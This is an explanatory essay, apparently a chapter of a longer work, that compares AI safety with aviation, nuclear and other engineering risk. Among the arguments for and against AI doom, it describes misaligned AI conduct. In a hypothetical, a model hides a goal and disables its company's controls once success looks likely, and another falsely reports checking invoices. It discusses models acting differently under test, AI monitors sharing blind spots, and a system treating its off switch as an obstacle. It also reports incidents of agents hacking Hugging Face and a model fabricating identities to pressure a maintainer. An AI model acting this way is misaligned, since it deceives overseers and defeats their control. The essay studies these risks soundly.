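"AI as Normal Technology" excludes military AI, where the pressure to give systems dangerous powers may be greatest. It also forecasts only the median outcome, without giving probabilities. A median forecast is a poor guide to the scale of possible harm because it leaves out unlikely catastrophes. If AI had a 90% chance of developing like electricity and a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the forecast would be correct, but the catastrophe would account for most of the expected harm.

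### The reply

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, published by the AI Futures Project in 2025, replies directly to the essay. The group had earlier published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research. The group expects AI to enter a cycle of self-improvement within 2 to 10 years of the reply, and thinks today's estimates of what AI can't do will no longer hold after that.

The paper argues that the boldest users determine how quickly AI is adopted. Hospitals may take years to approve a sepsis tool, but 76% of doctors in one survey had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without their institution's involvement. In another survey, the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. These figures count people who use AI but do not measure how heavily they rely on it, a distinction Narayanan and Kapoor draw with their figures on working hours.

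The group's stronger argument is that slow adoption in most of the economy may not matter, because its main concern is with AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies are skilled users and face little regulation, so they can start using a new model for research almost immediately.

It also rejects the idea that self-driving cars show a fixed limit on how fast AI can learn. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months of occasional practice. The group argues that the cars took decades because AI learned less from each hour of experience, and that this could improve. This is a fair answer about learning to drive, but researchers would still have to wait several years to find out whether a drug is safe after several years of use.

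Both sides expect AI research to become automated gradually, but the AI Futures Project adds that a gradual rise can still be too steep for anyone to adapt to. It sees little use in objecting that intelligence has no single scale. Size has no single scale either, since it can mean height, weight or volume, but a jumbo jet is larger than a person by any sensible measure. The group also disputes the claims that control without alignment would be enough and that governments can give speculative risks low priority.

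### Evidence from 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction of slow adoption has held up fairly well in high-stakes work, as the cautious Utah prescribing pilot and Swedish breast-screening trial suggest. Spending on AI has grown much faster. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was on course to grow 8 times in 2026. Revenue does not show which tasks customers use AI for, so rapid growth is compatible with caution in hospitals.

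METR's findings fit the AI Futures Project's account of adoption inside AI companies. They also fit Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation of gradual automation, because AI still could not do the most important research by itself. The two sides disagree about what comes next. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. If progress kept accelerating as models took over more of the research, that would be strong evidence for the AI Futures Project. If progress levelled off despite better models, that would support those who expect experiments and computing power to limit it.

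The cyber results challenge Narayanan and Kapoor's argument more directly. They described a gap between what AI can do at its best and what it can do reliably. In April a model completed AISI's easier test in 3 of 10 attempts, but by December two models had completed a harder one in all 23 finished runs. Narayanan and Kapoor also proposed relying mainly on defences outside the model. Zero Energy had such defences, and both models got through them. A security team watching for attacks might have stopped the models, so the result weakens the case for relying on automated defences more than the case for resilience as a whole.

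### Between a normal technology and extinction

The computer scientist Cal Newport expects AI to cause serious cyber harm but not human extinction. The evidence so far is compatible with this. A computer attack usually kills people indirectly, for example by shutting down a hospital, and survivors can disconnect machines and restore backups. But a hazard can threaten civilisation without causing extinction. If attacks cut off electricity, water and payments across many countries for months, a large part of the population might die, and engineers would have to try to restore supplies without their usual networks.

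Narayanan and Kapoor explain that the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risk, such as an open takeover by an uncontrollable superintelligence, from accumulative risk, in which many smaller AI harms build up over time. For example, cyberattacks might weaken infrastructure while manipulation erodes trust in governments. Each harm would be bounded, but together they could leave society so fragile that a shock it would once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

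The formula for defences against extinction multiplies the chances that prevention, response and recovery will fail, so small changes to each could together have a large effect. If AI raised each chance of failure from 10% to 20%, extinction would be eight times as likely, even though each defence would still work 80% of the time.

Narayanan and Kapoor agree that gradual harms such as inequality, mass surveillance and the decline of democracy deserve more attention than a sudden takeover. They blame people and companies pursuing their own interests, whereas Kasirzadeh's account depends more on attackers. They also think these harms are unlikely to threaten humanity's existence. But a permanent loss of humanity's ability to govern itself would be a civilisational catastrophe even if nobody died. It would also be harder to notice than a poisonous medicine. The doctors in Tulsa could report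 that their patients had died after taking the elixir, but with a gradual loss of self-government there might be no moment when people realised something had gone wrong.

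## Can AI be made safe by trial and error, as aircraft were?

Engineers made jet aircraft safe by flying them, studying the crashes and changing the design. Yann LeCun expects AI to become safe in the same way. His critics answer that trial and error works only if people survive their errors and can try again, which might not be possible with a powerful enough AI system.

### The turbojet argument

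LeCun put the argument to reporters in Paris in June 2023, according to Taylor (2023), in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*. He compared people who ask how anyone could make human-level AI safe to someone in 1930 asking the same about turbojets. His reasoning has four premises and a conclusion:

1. In 1930 nobody could have said how to make a turbojet safe, because nobody had built one.
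2. Engineers later made turbojets "incredibly reliable and safe" through decades of refinement.
3. Nobody has built human-level AI, so nobody can yet say how to make it safe.
4. AI resembles turbojets in whatever allowed refinement to work.
5. Therefore engineers will probably make AI safe by refinement too.

The first three premises establish only that not knowing how to make a machine safe doesn't prove it can't be done. The British engineer Frank Whittle applied for a patent on a turbojet in January 1930 but did not run one until 1937, and he could hardly have listed the faults that later engineers would find. The prediction also requires the fourth premise.

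Yann LeCun has given several reasons to believe that AI can be made safe by trial and error, as aircraft were. In a 2023 TIME interview, he rejected the idea that a slightly flawed superintelligence would take over as soon as someone turned it on. He compared this scenario to building the first transatlantic jet and putting a thousand people in it without a test flight. He would also build AI systems around fixed objectives so that they could not produce an output that broke the rules. He sees no link between intelligence and a desire to dominate, and cites orangutans as clever animals without that desire. In Paris he added that AI would still run in a data centre with an off switch, and that if developers realise a system isn't safe, "you just don't build it".

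TIME's editors added a note to the interview pointing out that aviation's trial and error had killed thousands of passengers. Even with test flights, the industry still had to learn from crashes, as it did with the Comet.

LeCun's confidence has not weakened since. In May 2026 he saw "nothing qualitatively different" between AI and earlier technological revolutions, according to Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026). In October he told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that recent incidents of AI agents running out of control did not worry him. In one such incident in July, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. LeCun blamed badly designed sandboxes, the sealed-off environments in which developers run agents, and called such incidents "totally preventable".

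In Seoul on 12 October, Yann LeCun again compared AI with jets, saying that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building a jet (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, in Korean). He also argued that AI advances gradually in many separate fields, so no system could suddenly appear and rule humanity. He expects better safeguards to contain cyber risks (Jo, 2026, *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world*).

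LeCun does criticise today's agents. In a lecture that Brown University (2026) reported in April, he said that producing an action without being able to predict its consequences "might be dangerous". His company, AMI Labs, is developing "world models", which predict how the physical world will change in response to an action. This is a sensible aim, but it makes his forecast harder to support, because if the next kind of AI works on different principles from today's language models, developers will learn less about its faults from their experience with language models.

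### The car without brakes

LeCun had made an earlier comparison with cars in a Facebook post, which *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes in full. He wrote that robots could take over the world only after many "stupid engineering mistakes", like building a car with no seat belts, no brakes and a 1,000-horsepower engine that nobody could turn off. He labelled the post as not really serious, and proposed building a second, specialised AI to destroy any malevolent one.

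Luke Muehlhauser, a former executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, took the proposed AI duel as a joke and answered the rest of LeCun's comments. LeCun had said that any danger was decades away, and Muehlhauser replied that he and Nick Bostrom had been saying so all along. LeCun had also assumed that a dangerous AI would have to be malevolent, but Muehlhauser knew of nobody who worried about that. The concern was "convergent instrumental goals", which are intermediate aims, such as acquiring resources, that help with almost any final goal and may harm people incidentally.

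He quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who had described the problem mathematically. If a system optimises something that depends on only some of the variables it controls, it will often push the others to extreme values. Suppose an AI system divides 100 units of water between a power station, which gets x, and a town, which gets y:

x + y = 100

The system is told to produce as much electricity as possible, which depends only on x. The best solution is x = 100 and y = 0, so the town gets no water, although nobody wanted to harm it. A less capable system might reach only x = 60 and leave the town 40 units, which could be enough. The instructions are equally faulty in both cases, but the harm grows as the system becomes more capable.

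Muehlhauser did not directly answer the comparison with a car, but Russell's point suggests a reply. Any mechanic would notice that a car had no brakes, but the water system might have a working off switch, pass every inspection, and still cut off the town's water before anyone thought to use the switch. A more capable system might also treat the switch as an obstacle, since the system can't produce electricity while it is off.

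LeCun's fixed rules would help here. A rule that y must never fall below 30 would protect the town, but only if the designers thought of the town when they wrote the rules. He told TIME that writing such rules is less difficult than people think, because it resembles writing laws for people. But lawmaking also relies on trial and error, because legislators rarely close every loophole at the first attempt and have to amend the law after someone exploits one.

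### Technologies that did not become safe

LeCun often supports his forecast with history. At the Munk Debate on AI, held in Toronto in June 2023, he recalled that people had once raised alarms about writing, the printing press and trains. These alarms look foolish now, but the list may suffer from survivorship bias, the mistake of judging a whole group by only the members that survived some selection. Trains are still in use partly because they became safe. People abandoned or banned many technologies that stayed dangerous, so those come to mind less easily.

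Looking only at technologies still in use doesn't show how often alarming technologies become safe. Suppose 100 new technologies caused alarm, and 70 of them became safe while people gave up the other 30. All 70 still in use would be safe, which would make the success rate look like 100% instead of 70%. It would still look like 100% if only 20 had become safe and people had given up the other 80.

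A few cases that people rarely mention alongside trains and jets make the record look less uniform.

| Technology | Harm | How people dealt with it |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen passenger airships | The *Hindenburg* fire of 1937 killed 36 people | Operators abandoned them |
| Asbestos | Its fibres cause fatal lung disease | Britain banned the last type in 1999, a century after a factory inspector reported the danger |
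| Leaded petrol | Lead damaged children's brains | Governments banned it, the last in 2021 |
| Thalidomide | It injured more than 10,000 babies | Companies withdrew it, and it later returned under strict controls for other illnesses |
| Jet airliners | Comets broke up in flight | Engineers refined the design |

Only the jet airliner fits LeCun's description well. Doctors use thalidomide safely today because they keep it away from pregnant women, although the drug is still just as harmful to a fetus. In the other three cases, people solved the problem by giving up the technology.

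The survivorship objection therefore weakens the claim that refinement makes new technologies safe. But the fuller record also shows that people usually recognise a harmful technology and stop using it, which supports LeCun's view that developers would decline to build an unsafe AI. This can take a very long time, as it did with asbestos. People also have to be able to stop, and they could with asbestos and lead because neither could resist a ban.

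A fair sample would start with every technology introduced in a period chosen before anyone looked at how those technologies turned out. It would include weapons, which often become more dangerous as engineers improve them, and products whose harm is still in dispute. It would also give more weight to technologies that resemble AI in relevant ways. We can learn little from the printing press about whether people could correct a machine that acts on its own.

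Even that sample could not include a technology that wiped out humanity, because nobody would be left to compile it. Living people will always find a history free of such disasters, whether the disasters were never likely or humanity was lucky. The sample is therefore poor evidence either that AI is dangerous or that it is safe, and a forecast has to rest on how AI works rather than on how often earlier alarms were false.

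### Failures that nobody can correct

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, makes a different objection in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong on 4 May 2026. He argues that humanity will get only one real attempt at artificial superintelligence (ASI). He uses "oneshotness" to mean that a bad enough failure rules out another try, and suggests "irretrievability" as a name that people may find harder to misunderstand.

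His main examples are spacecraft. NASA launched the Mars Observer probe in September 1992 at a cost of $813 million. It lost contact with the probe after 330 days, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best explanation is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve, collected in the pipes during the 11-month flight, and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA could test a probe in a vacuum chamber or spin it in a centrifuge, but it couldn't reproduce 11 months of weightlessness on Earth. Engineers could have replaced a leaking valve in a workshop, but they couldn't repair one on a probe close to Mars.

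NASA designed an earlier spacecraft, the Viking 1 lander, so that engineers could repair its software by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to make its ageing battery last longer. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive a correction. LeCun's off switch might fail in a similar way, because a fault in a system can also disable the means of correcting it.

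Yudkowsky also answers the argument that gradual progress will give people time. He argues that gradual change helps only if people can respond faster than the danger grows. In 1940 the German army crossed into France one unit after another, and the French could watch it coming, but they couldn't rebuild their border fortifications between one unit and the next.

He argues that developers can safely experiment only on AI systems too weak to overpower humanity. When they run one that could, they will have to rely on what they learned from the weaker ones. He compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether they can be trusted with a billion. The same person has far more to gain by stealing the billion.

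A commenter on the essay adds that an AI system may be able to tell a test from real use and behave differently, whereas rockets and cars don't detect when they are being tested. Some Volkswagen diesel cars were a partial exception. The company wrote engine software that recognised an official emissions test and cleaned the exhaust fully only during the test. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers discovered this by measuring exhaust in ordinary traffic. Developers can also monitor AI systems in ordinary use, but this helps only if people can survive the failures it reveals.

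Yudkowsky acknowledges that the comparison with spacecraft has a limit. NASA lost Mars Observer permanently but was able to try again, launching Mars Global Surveyor in 1996 and studying the planet with it for nine years. The loss of Mars Observer shows that competent engineers can test a machine thoroughly and still lose it to something they couldn't reproduce. No space probe can show whether an AI failure would also destroy the people who might learn from it.

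### What people can learn before the critical attempt

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI models from human feedback, partly agrees. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to an earlier essay by Yudkowsky, he accepts that developers must get alignment right on the first critical attempt. But he thinks they can learn a great deal before then from experiments and failures, for instance by building small models that reproduce a suspected problem, and can apply ordinary methods of research and development.

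Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher, made a similar list of disagreements that year. He thought Yudkowsky was playing down the value of trial and error in attempts that aren't critical. AI systems might also begin to deceive people before they were good at it, which would give developers some chances to catch and correct the behaviour.

Yudkowsky says he never claimed that experiments teach nothing, and NASA obviously learned from earlier probes. His question is whether people will learn enough. One of his defenders, in the comments on the essay, imagines an artist who asks whether this month's sales will cover the rent. Telling the artist that selling paintings brings in money doesn't answer that question.

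Marks set out his position more fully in the same discussion in 2026. He expects a series of critical attempts, with some chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe at each new level of capability. With chances p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, the earlier formula for ruin becomes

chance of catastrophe = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

With five levels and a 10% chance of catastrophe at each, the overall chance is about 41%. Marks thinks that work on weaker systems can lower the chance at each level substantially. Developers can study how to align and control these systems, use them for safety research, and strengthen society's defences before the next level arrives. If that work halved the chance at every level, the overall chance would fall to about 23%. But if the fifth system was so different that the lessons did not apply, and it had a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, the overall chance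 would be about 59%, even with the first four chances halved.

Marks and Yudkowsky agree that there will be critical attempts but disagree about how well lessons from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones. Marks says this depends on how similar the systems are, how much time developers have with the weaker ones, and how well they use that time. He also expects the series of critical attempts to end, either in catastrophe or when people can hand the work to AI systems that will manage it properly. Another commenter doubts that this handover would end the series, because those systems would keep building successors, each of which would also have to turn out well.

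New systems resemble earlier ones to varying degrees. A further comment on the essay contrasts the first rocket to reach orbit with a capsule identical to ten that have already carried astronauts safely. A new frontier model falls between the two. Its developers may combine several changes that they tested only separately or on a small scale, so the full-size model could behave unexpectedly.

Such surprises occur even in physics. In 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, recounts that its designers expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15. The full-scale test showed that they were wrong to assume one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute almost nothing. The fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation, but the designers survived and could correct their calculations.

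### Two faults, one visible and one hidden

A simplified example shows why people can accept the value of experiments and still disagree about trial and error. Suppose a company builds AI models to manage its accounts and gives each new model 10,000 test tasks. In 2% of tasks, the first model reports checking invoices it never opened. The testers find about 200 of these false reports, the developers change the training, and a second round of tests finds none. Under a statistical rule of thumb called the "rule of three", if n independent tests produce no failures, the true failure rate is probably below 3/n. Here that is 3 in 10,000, so the company has good reason to believe it has almost eliminated the fault.

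Now suppose the models also have a goal that nobody intended, and would disable the company's controls to pursue it if the odds were good enough. Failure would lead to retraining, which counts nine times as heavily against the goal as success counts in its favour. If q is the chance of success, an attempt is worthwhile for the model only when

q > 9 × (1 − q)

which means that q must be above 90%. Each new model is more capable than the last, so its chance of success rises.

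| Model | Chance of success | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1% | No attempts in 10,000 tests |
| Second | 20% | No attempts in 10,000 tests |
| Third | 60% | No attempts in 10,000 tests |
| Fourth | 95% | The model makes an attempt and will probably succeed |

The rule of three gives the same reassuring figure for the first three models as it did for the invoices. That figure is correct for models that face poor odds, but it can't be extended to a model that faces good odds. More tests of the first three models would not help, because the condition that triggers the fault never occurs in them.

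This example is deliberately extreme. As Marks's point about clumsy deception suggests, it leaves out the mistakes that weak models make, including mistakes about their own chances of success. If the second model overrated its chances in one test in 1,000, it would make about ten attempts in 10,000 tests. The chance that the testers would see none of them is about 1 in 22,000, so they would almost certainly discover the hidden goal while the company could still switch the model off.

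Developers would then have to remove the goal. If they retrained the model until the attempts stopped, they might have eliminated the goal, or they might only have taught the model to judge better when an attempt would succeed. The test results would look the same in both cases, so they would need other evidence to tell which had happened, such as from a reliable method of examining what happens inside the model.

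### What recent evidence suggests

The incidents of 2026 give some support to Christiano and Marks. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Claude Mythos 5 invented fake identities to put pressure on a software maintainer, while people could still notice and respond. If dangerous behaviour usually appears this early and this openly, developers will have many chances to learn from it. LeCun takes an even milder view of the Hugging Face incident. He told Forlini that the agents were doing "exactly what they've been asked to do" and blamed the sandboxes. On that reading, it was an ordinary engineering failure that could be fixed much as a recall fixes a faulty car.

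A better sandbox may not hold the next model, however. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to break into the Zero Energy network but GPT-6 Astra succeeded, so a company that had tested the network only against Sol could have wrongly concluded that its defences were sound. These results are evidence of what the models can do, and don't show that either would attack a network without being told to. But the hidden fault in the example becomes dangerous when a model gains an ability that earlier ones lacked, and Zero Energy shows that models can gain such an ability quickly.

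Waymo's trouble with school buses in 2025 is a smaller case of the same kind. Its earlier record was accurate but did not carry over to a new version of the software. Waymo could learn from the violations because none ended in a collision.

The pace of development also matters, because Marks's hopes depend partly on having enough time with weaker systems. METR found that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, which suggests that this time is getting shorter. Developers can partly compensate by using AI to speed up safety research too, which is one of the uses Marks has in mind for weaker systems.

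Developers could measure how well lessons carry over from one model to the next. After correcting a fault in one model, they could publish a prediction of how often it would appear in the next, then check it. Accurate predictions over several generations, including some with large jumps in ability, would strengthen the case for trial and error. In an exchange about whether experiments could settle such questions, Yudkowsky (2016) worried that the answer might not come before the "mission-critical stage". Predictions about successive models could narrow the disagreement before then, but the final prediction would still concern a system more powerful than any that people had safely tested.

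## Can AI be held to a numerical limit on risk, as aircraft are?

Before an airliner carries passengers, its maker must show that any system failure that could destroy it will happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. A similar limit for AI would be attractive because regulators could enforce it before a catastrophe happened, but someone would have to show that an AI system met it.

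### Where one in a billion comes from

British regulators worked out the figure while certifying Concorde, the supersonic airliner. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) retraces their steps. In the 1960s, airliners had about one severe accident per million flight hours, and the regulators estimated that faults in the aircraft's systems caused a tenth of them. They decided that a new design should do no worse:

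1/1,000,000 × 1/10 = 1/10,000,000 per flight hour

To check a design against this total, engineers would have had to analyse every system on the aircraft together. The regulators simplified the task by assuming that about 100 different failure conditions, such as the loss of all hydraulic power, could destroy the aircraft. They gave each an equal share of the risk:

1/10,000,000 ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000 per flight hour

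Regulators chose the number 100 "arbitrarily", according to *System Design and Analysis*, the equivalent guidance from Europe's Joint Aviation Authorities. The FAA has kept the resulting limit because aircraft designed under it have proved acceptably safe in service.

Less serious failures may happen more often, and each step up in severity makes the limit 100 times as strict.

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest probability per flight hour |
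|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Passengers in distress, crew much busier | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Death or serious injury of a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

### Nuclear plants and large accidents

Nuclear regulators measure risk per year of reactor operation. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decided in 1986 that a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to a neighbour's existing risk of dying in an accident. Its staff turn this into two benchmarks: damage to the reactor core no more than once in 10,000 reactor-years, and a large, early release of radioactivity no more than once in 100,000. For the chance of an accident at a nuclear site killing 100 people or more, British inspectors use a ceiling of 1 in 100,000 a year and want operators to aim for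 1 in 10 million.

If regulators cared only about expected deaths, an accident that killed ten times as many people would have to be ten times as rare. Some demand more. The Dutch guideline for plants that handle dangerous chemicals sets the highest yearly chance of an accident killing N or more people at

1/(1,000 × N²)

This limit allows an accident with 10 deaths once in 100,000 years, but one with 100 deaths only once in 10 million years. It is stricter for large accidents partly because a town can cope with ten small accidents spread over many years more easily than with one that overwhelms its hospitals. Estimates for very large accidents are also less reliable, because when losses are heavy-tailed, there are few examples of the largest ones.

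An industry may fail to meet the limit set for it. Five power reactors have melted down, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima, in roughly 20,000 reactor-years worldwide. That is about one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years, more than twice the NRC's benchmark, although the Soviet and Japanese reactors did not have to meet American rules.

### What testing can prove

The rule of three, which gave the failure rate for the invoice-checking model, comes from a short calculation. If a system fails with probability p in each trial, its chance of getting through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record:

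(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

To show with 95% confidence that a failure happens less than once in a billion hours, an airline would need to fly three billion hours without that failure. A single aircraft flying nonstop would take about 342,000 years. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 1,000 years.

Self-driving cars have the same problem on a smaller scale. In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that self-driving cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show that they were as safe as human drivers, who then had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. If the cars were 20% safer than people, proving it would take about 5 billion miles, or 225 years for the same fleet.

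Waymo's cars had driven almost 275 million miles by June 2026, but they used many versions of its software, and the calculation assumes that the cars do not change. It also assumes no fatal crashes, and a single one would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

Software makes the problem worse, as Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA showed in their 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a program with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see it fail, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies.

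The two engineers also examined possible short cuts. In one, programmers fix each bug as they find it and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. In one experimental program, the chance of failure on each input fell from 98% after the first correction to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years.

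Another shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the answer most of them give. If each version fails on one input in a million, independently of the others, two of them will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But programmers may make the same mistakes. To test this, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found that they failed together far more often than independent versions would have. A long test might not reveal the problem either. Butler and Finelli give an example in which testers could run the versions for 100 years, see no joint failure, and still overestimate the system's reliability several hundredfold.

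In one respect, AI is easier to test than an aircraft. A company can run thousands of copies of a chatbot at once, and if a test conversation cost a tenth of a cent, three billion of them would cost $3 million. If none failed, that would show that the chatbot failed in fewer than one in a billion such conversations. But someone would have to recognise every failure, including advice that sounded sensible but was wrong. The test conversations would also have to resemble real ones, and an attacker would look for prompts that the testers had missed.

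Even a chatbot that failed in only one in a billion conversations might not be safe enough. If people had a billion conversations a day with it, it would fail about once a day. That could be acceptable if the failure was a bad recipe, but not if it was usable help with a biological weapon.

### How aviation meets a limit it cannot test

Aircraft engineers reach one in a billion by calculation. They divide the aircraft into parts whose failure rates they can measure, and arrange the parts so that several must fail before the aircraft is lost. Suppose a pump fails once in a million hours, and its backup is broken without anyone knowing for one hour in every 1,000. The chance of losing both is

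1/1,000,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000,000 per flight hour

The fleet flies three million hours a year, just enough to establish a failure rate of one per million hours. It could therefore test the pump in one year, though it would need 1,000 years to test the whole system.

The multiplication is valid only if the pump and its backup fail independently. Engineers therefore look for anything that could disable both, such as a fire, a burst tyre or the same mistake by a mechanic, and install the two apart. Since the Comet crashes, they have also known the physics of how repeated loads crack metal, so they can calculate how long a part will last and add a safety margin.

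In addition to the probability calculation, the FAA requires designers to assume that any single part may fail on any flight, however reliable it seems, and the aircraft must survive the failure. A calculated probability of one in a billion does not satisfy this rule if experience suggests that the failure can happen.

The FAA does not require a number for every risk. It does not think it feasible to calculate how often pilots and mechanics make mistakes, and the European guidance leaves out sabotage. Engineers also cannot look up a failure rate for software. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a software standard that gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development data, because its writers had no confidence in the results. Regulators instead require programmers to follow a strict process: write down what the software must do, check that the list is complete,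 and verify that the program does it. The process is stricter for software whose faults would have worse consequences.

The method depends on sound judgement about what will happen after a failure. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people, after software acting on data from a single faulty sensor repeatedly pushed their noses down. Boeing had rated such a fault as less than catastrophic because it expected pilots to correct it within seconds.

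### What AI lacks

A frontier model has no separate parts, like an aircraft's pumps, whose failure rates developers could measure and multiply. Its behaviour comes from billions of weights that training adjusts together. Johnson and Butler explain in *Design for Validation* that an accurate reliability analysis needs a small number of components whose failures interact in simple ways. Engineers can also predict the life of a wing from the loads on it, but AI developers have no theory that predicts a model's behaviour from its weights.

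The strict process for aircraft software does not transfer easily to AI either. Flight-control software has a limited job, so its makers can list everything it must do. Nobody could write such a list for a chatbot that answers questions about anything.

Backups are possible but may not be independent. Suppose an AI agent attempts something dangerous in one task in 100,000, and a second AI system that monitors it misses one dangerous act in 1,000. If the two fail independently, a dangerous act gets through once in 100 million tasks. But if the monitor is a copy of the same model and has the same blind spot, it might miss nearly every dangerous act, and the rate would be close to one in 100,000. Using another company's model might help, but companies train their models on much of the same text, and the 27 programs failed together even though different people wrote them.

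AI can come closer to the aviation standard when people treat it as a part that will sometimes fail. If an AI system controls a water valve, for example, a mechanical stop could prevent the valve from closing completely. Engineers could then measure how often the stop fails without needing to know how often the AI system does. This works when they can list the dangerous outcomes and physically block each one, which is much harder with an agent that writes software and uses the internet.

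### Would you board the plane?

In March 2023, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, co-founders of the Center for Humane Technology, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari compared AI with aircraft in a *New York Times* essay. They asked whether readers would board an airliner if half of the engineers who built it saw a 10% chance of it crashing and killing everyone aboard.

The numbers come from the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* by AI Impacts, a research group. It contacted about 4,271 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 (17%) replied. To fit in more questions, the group gave some questions to only a random subset of participants.

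| Question | Median answer |
|---|---|
| Chance that the long-run effect of human-level AI is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 5% |
| Chance that AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |
| Chance that human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 10% |

The essay's figure matches the last row, which is based on 162 answers, although the essay mentioned more than 700 researchers. The last question is also narrower than the one before it, so its probability should be lower, but it is higher. AI Impacts suggests that this could be chance, since different people answered the two questions, or that a specific story may have seemed more believable than a general one. But the first question gives almost the same result as the essay, with 48% of respondents putting the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more,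 while 25% put it at zero.

A larger survey in 2023 had similar results. AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers and received 2,778 replies (15%). The median answer was 5% on every question about extinction or similar outcomes except one, where it was 10%. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance.

Critics suspect that worried researchers were more likely to reply. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, by Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, answers that the invitation did not mention risk and that about 95% of those who started the 2023 survey finished it. Respondents who had thought little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. This is good evidence that committed activists did not produce the result, but it also raises doubts about how informative the number is, since people who had hardly considered the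 subject gave the same answer as everyone else. Some may have chosen a small round number to mean "unlikely but possible".

Grace accepts that the forecasts are probably not very reliable. She values them mainly because they disprove the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried, and because governments that decide how to treat AI are relying on some guess about its future anyway.

Comparing the surveyed researchers to aircraft engineers makes the survey sound more authoritative than it is. An aircraft engineer knows the design and has data from similar aircraft, whereas the researchers were guessing about machines that nobody had designed, and most of them did not work on the leading models. Even so, the plane would be acceptable only if their estimates were far too high. If half of the engineers said 10% and the other half said zero, the average would be 5%, which is about 685,000 times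 the risk of death that airline passengers faced per boarding in 2018–2022 (one in 13.7 million).

Refusing advanced AI also differs from refusing to board a plane. The passenger stays safely at home, but the world gives up cures that AI might find and disasters it could help prevent. Someone fleeing a war might reasonably board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing. But that passenger decides only for himself, while AI developers would be taking the risk for everyone. Developers can also keep working to make AI safer before going ahead, and a 10% chance of catastrophe is a reason to do so, even for someone who badly wants the benefits.

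### How unlikely must a catastrophe be?

The philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the worse a possible harm is, the less likely it must be before anyone may ignore it. He was responding to an editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". He places the heavier burden of proof on those who want to set the danger aside, because wrongly ignoring it would do far more harm than wrongly investigating it.

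He illustrates this with the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. NASA managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at one in 100,000 flights. NASA's engineers thought it was about one in 100. The shuttles flew 135 times and two were lost, so the engineers were much closer.

For AI that could threaten all of humanity, Price proposes a very rough upper bound on risk taken from commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident per 10 million flights. This limit is lenient, since a one-in-10-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 expected deaths. The Dutch formula would allow such an event less than once in 10²² years, but no evidence could ever show that an AI met that standard. A limit per flight makes sense because flights are separate and similar, but Price doesn't say whether his limit for AI applies to each model,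 each year or the whole future.

Narayanan and Kapoor have argued that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. There are no similar past events to count and no accepted theory from which to calculate the risk, so a regulator could not tell whether a developer's estimate of one in 10 million was correct or off by a factor of a million. Aviation practice supports their argument, since the FAA applies its numerical risk limits only to hazards that engineers can treat statistically.

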